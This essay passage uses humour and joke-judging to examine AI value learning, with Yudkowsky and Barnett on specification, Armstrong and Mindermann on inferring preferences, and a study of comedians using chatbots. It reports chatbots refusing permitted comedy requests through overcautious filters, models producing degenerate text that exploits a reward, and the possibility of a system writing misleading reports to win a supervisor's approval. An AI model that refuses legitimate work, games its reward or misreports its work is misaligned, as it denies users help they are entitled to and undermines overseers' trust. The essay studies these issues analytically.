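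Leaving out boredom does this damage only because the program can choose any schedule. If it had to pick from sets that comedians had already performed, none would repeat one joke a hundred times, and the omission would make almost no difference. Value is fragile in this sense mainly when the search is powerful, as with the over-optimised joke judges.

Telling the program not to repeat itself wouldn't be enough, because boredom is complicated too, and deciding what counts as new is itself a tacit judgement. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. A summary in MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* (2013) explains that people don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but do want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game. Changing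 the shade of the pixels wouldn't make it a new game. Likewise, changing the plumber in a joke to an electrician doesn't make a new joke, yet fans can enjoy a comedian's catchphrase for years.

Some critics reply that any capable machine would develop a kind of boredom, because a machine that gets stuck doing one thing rarely achieves its goals. Yudkowsky answers that efficient exploration comes to an end. The comedy program might try thousands of jokes to find the best one, but it would then have no reason to tell any other, whereas people want some novelty for its own sake.

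A narrow target can be easy to hit if someone is aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because designers were trying to build them. So the complexity of human values doesn't by itself show that machines will miss them. It does mean that machines have to get those values from somewhere, and examples of what people choose are one possible source.

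### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Matthew Barnett thinks language models have already made much of this easier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he distinguishes giving a machine a usable measure of human values from getting it to care about that measure. He argues that MIRI's researchers had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to providing the measure. People could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as reasonable as an ordinary person's.

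This requires more than understanding, because a machine that understood our values might lie about them or refuse to answer. GPT-4 gave its verdicts openly and usually did what people meant. Barnett contrasts this with a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, who used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of a badly specified AI. The broom is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Barnett concludes that human values are too complex to write down by hand, but that this complexity is little evidence of how hard they are to learn.

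The caption experiments support Barnett's point about learning, since GPT-4o predicted *New Yorker* voters' choices well after training on past votes. They give less support to the idea that a model can supply the judgement on request, because prompting alone worked much less well. However, Barnett was writing about everyday moral questions, and people probably agree more about those than about cartoons.

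Yudkowsky says that this misses his point. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, he explains that the essay was about how much a machine's goals must contain, not about what a superintelligent machine could predict or understand. A con artist may know exactly what his victim cares about, which makes him more dangerous.

Barnett accepts that a model can predict what people value without caring about it, and he never claimed that GPT-4 cared. He argues that with a good measure of what people value, developers would only have to make a machine care about maximising that measure, which is a simpler goal than the whole of human values. Yudkowsky objects that the measure has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If a person supplies the score by pressing a button, a machine could raise it by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett is more hopeful that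 supervisors can stay in control, partly because judging work is usually easier than producing it. Many readers, for example, can recognise a good caption without being able to write one. But automated judges that did well on ordinary captions and pictures made serious mistakes when judging work that other models had optimised.

Barnett and Yudkowsky would both expect a powerful model to predict which jokes people like, so better predictions can't settle their disagreement. Barnett expects models' behaviour to generally stay close to what users mean as the models' judgement improves. Yudkowsky thinks a model can know what users mean and still act differently, and that this becomes more dangerous as systems get better at finding other ways to score well.

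Recent experiments give each side a little support. In the 2026 joke-writing competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only a simple prompt to do what the organisers meant, and it showed no sign of the broom's literal-mindedness. But the models in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) could write with much more variety than they did when asked for a single answer. In Carl Lange's 2026 thesis, some training settings made a caption-writing model produce degenerate text that exploited the reward.

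The developers trained these models on imperfect scores, and the models did what earned high scores. This doesn't show that a model had aims of its own, but it does show that a model may have an ability and not use it, which Yudkowsky's argument requires. A more direct test would be to train a model to write stories for a flawed judge, then ask the same model which of its stories readers would like best. If it answered correctly but kept writing the stories the judge preferred, its developers would know that the problem was what the training rewarded rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

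### The same laugh with three explanations

Learning values from behaviour is difficult even for a machine designed to help, because behaviour depends on people's mistakes and habits as well as on what they value. Suppose Maya laughs at 80% of her boss's jokes during meetings. She may find all of those jokes funny. Or she may find only 20% of her boss's jokes funny and laugh at three-quarters of the rest, either to be polite or because her colleagues are laughing. Choosing jokes to please her would require knowing which of these three explanations was true, and the 80% figure fits them all.

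Changing the setting helps. The table shows how often Maya would laugh under each explanation.

| Explanation | Boss and colleagues present | Only the boss present | Alone with a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Politeness | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Conformity | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose that Maya laughs at 80%, 80% and 20% of the jokes in the three settings, and that she is alone in the last. These figures fit two explanations. She may enjoy only 20% of the jokes and laugh at some of the others out of politeness when she has company. Or she may enjoy 80% of them but, because people laugh less when they are alone, laugh aloud at only a quarter of those when she is by herself.

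Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person's behaviour as

π = p(R)

Here R is the reward function, which represents what the person values by giving a number to everything she might do. The planner, p, turns those values into her behaviour, π, and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

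Behaviour alone can't rule out any set of values. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely. More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also show that however a machine then acts, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's losses at least half as bad as the worst possible.

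Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of it. By that measure, some absurd explanations count as very simple. One is that Maya values nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and succeeds perfectly. Describing either explanation takes little more than describing her behaviour.

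A third absurd explanation is that Maya hates good jokes but is fairly bad at avoiding them. She would behave the same way if she loved good jokes and were equally good at finding them. In symbols, if −p is a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R). Adding the two minus signs makes a program only a few characters longer, so simplicity is little help in telling whether someone wants something or its opposite.

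A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to say which of Maya's choices were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference. They argue only informally that sensible explanations are longer, and they call the claim a conjecture.

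Their solution is to add assumptions that observation can't supply, about what people value or how they make mistakes. They call these *normative assumptions* and connect the need for them with Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

The methods in the earlier sections rely on assumptions of this kind. The Bradley–Terry formula treats people's choices as noisy but basically sensible, meaning that they pick the better joke more often than the worse one. More data averages out random mistakes, but if people consistently choose longer answers because length looks impressive, the formula treats length as part of what they value. The Music Lab researchers similarly assumed that the choices of listeners who couldn't see the download counts revealed what people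 liked. That is reasonable, but someone who mainly enjoys songs her friends are playing might disagree.

We could ask Maya what she finds funny, but her answer would also be behaviour we have to interpret. She might be polite to the interviewer, or adopt whatever reason came easily to mind, as the students with the posters seemed to do. It's still reasonable to assume she means what she says in an anonymous survey, and that assumption rules out most of the absurd explanations. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people explain each other's motives, so they may pick up our shared assumptions too. They could guess well despite the proof, but it means we can't check their guesses against behaviour alone.

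### Should a system aim at preferences at all?

A system with complete data on everyone's preferences might still optimize for the wrong thing. For example, a man may watch a reality show every night and wish he didn't. Preference data also omits people's reasons. If one reader rejects a story because it is dull and another rejects it because it mocks her religion, their choices are recorded as identical preference pairs.

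Putting everything on one scale also causes trouble. Most people would presumably save a stranger's life rather than a Bach fugue, but they may have no idea how many fugues would be worth a life. If a researcher made them choose often enough, the fitting procedure would still produce an exchange rate. That rate would look like a fact about their values even if they had no such rate in mind before the researcher asked.

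In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that preferences don't adequately capture human values. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A writing assistant would then behave like a good editor. It could tell a comedian that a joke was cruel and still help her improve it, whatever the average reader thought of the subject.

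This proposal would serve the man who regrets watching reality shows better than a viewing record does, because a good adviser takes regret into account. But people would have to agree on the standards, and they would bring their preferences to the negotiation. Many standards would also use words such as "respectful", which are as open to interpretation as the museum rubric's "engaging". So under the proposal, preferences would be one kind of evidence about how a system should behave, but developers would still need examples to show what the words mean.

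### Whose sense of humour?

Comedians have tried writing with assistants that developers trained to suit everybody. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten later online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing comedy with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Bard, then answered questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

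The comedians gave the chatbots an average score of 54.6 as creative tools, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Some found the chatbots useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a scene, but said they had to supply the funny parts themselves.

They also found that safety filters got in the way. When one woman asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, a chatbot replied with a statement about respect and inclusion. Another participant described the chatbot as uncomfortable writing about an Asian woman, but said it had written a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A comedian who writes dark material said the system had seemed to treat him as suicidal and stopped helping. Several argued that writers should do their own moderating, since they often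 try out bad or offensive versions on the way to a good one.

Mirowski and colleagues link the filters' mistakes to missing context. A word that is abusive from a stranger may be affectionate or defiant from a member of the group it describes, and a chatbot often has no information about who will say the line or to whom. Filters that block such words for everyone therefore most restrict the people most likely to have reclaimed them. The researchers recommend training models on values and language norms that particular communities have agreed on, instead of one set for the whole world.

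The study is better evidence of what these comedians experienced than of how often filters treat groups differently. Nobody ran the same request many times with only the identity changed, and the researchers had expected complaints about blandness and censorship. But they chose comedians who were already open to AI, which makes the poor ratings more striking. Four of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company made one of the chatbots, so they had no obvious reason to make the technology look bad.

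Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the findings shouldn't be read as a description of AI in 2026. The blandness seems to have persisted to some extent, since the newer models tested in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave such similar answers. But several companies now pay writers and designers to judge their models' work, and users can more easily adapt a model to their own style. It is less clear whether the refusals persist. To find out, researchers could send current models hundreds of requests for monologues that differ only in the speaker's identity.

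Training models for particular communities would leave some disagreements unresolved. One comedian wanted more black voices in the training data, while another worried that a machine able to reproduce a black comedian's voice would be appropriating it. A community's average can also hide a minority within it, just as a crowd's average hides private taste. A joke can also affect people outside its audience. If a club's regulars love jokes about their neighbours, a model can learn from their laughter what they like, but not whether the neighbours have a fair complaint.

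### How far taste resembles morality

The neighbours' complaint is moral, and it isn't clear how much we can learn about moral judgements from experiments on jokes. Judgements about morality and humour have a good deal in common. People often know that a remark was unkind, or that a joke was funny, before they can say why. No instrument can confirm either judgement. People partly agree about both, and in both cases what a crowd approves of may differ from what is good.

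How accurate a model needs to be depends on the stakes. A magazine could accept a caption model that was 82% accurate, since its worst mistake would be to lose a good joke. The same accuracy would be unacceptable in a hospital deciding whose refusal of treatment to respect, because the model would be wrong about one patient in six. Average accuracy is also less informative for medical decisions, because a single terrible one can matter more than hundreds of small ones. Moral questions may be easier in one respect, though. Almost everyone would agree that blowing up a building is a bad way to rescue someone's mother, while raters hardly agree at all about how funny a joke is. Poor results with captions therefore don't imply equally poor results with clear moral cases.

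People can also leave most disagreements about taste unresolved. Two students who like different posters can each take home their favourite, and a streaming service can give every listener a different playlist. Moral disagreements often can't be handled this way. A hospital needs one policy on refusing treatment and can't give a separate one to people who think it is wrong. When everyone has to share one answer, the method of combining judgements has to be fair to those who lose. This is also true of some disagreements about art, such as which statue a town should put in its main square.

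Reasons also play a different role in aesthetic judgements than in moral ones. For Sibley, a critic gives reasons to get someone to look again. Nobody has to stop enjoying a joke because an argument shows that it is badly made. In morals, we expect people to treat similar cases alike or to name a relevant difference. A judge who gave one thief a longer sentence than another because it felt right would have failed at her job, even if most people shared the feeling. So a model whose predictions nobody can explain may be acceptable for choosing captions but not for sentencing, even if it is equally accurate at both. Preferences that stated criteria fail to capture would also be more troubling in a court than in a magazine.

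The analogy is weakest for deception. Someone reading a caption sees all of it, and if she laughs sincerely, the caption has worked. Someone supervising an AI system over a month of work usually sees only part of what it did, perhaps in a report the system wrote. A misleading report could earn approval that the work itself wouldn't. A system that writes jokes has few opportunities to hide anything, apart from passing off an old joke as new. Experiments with jokes can therefore show how a system exploits a judge's bad taste, but they will rarely tell us whether it would deceive a judge who can't see all of its work.
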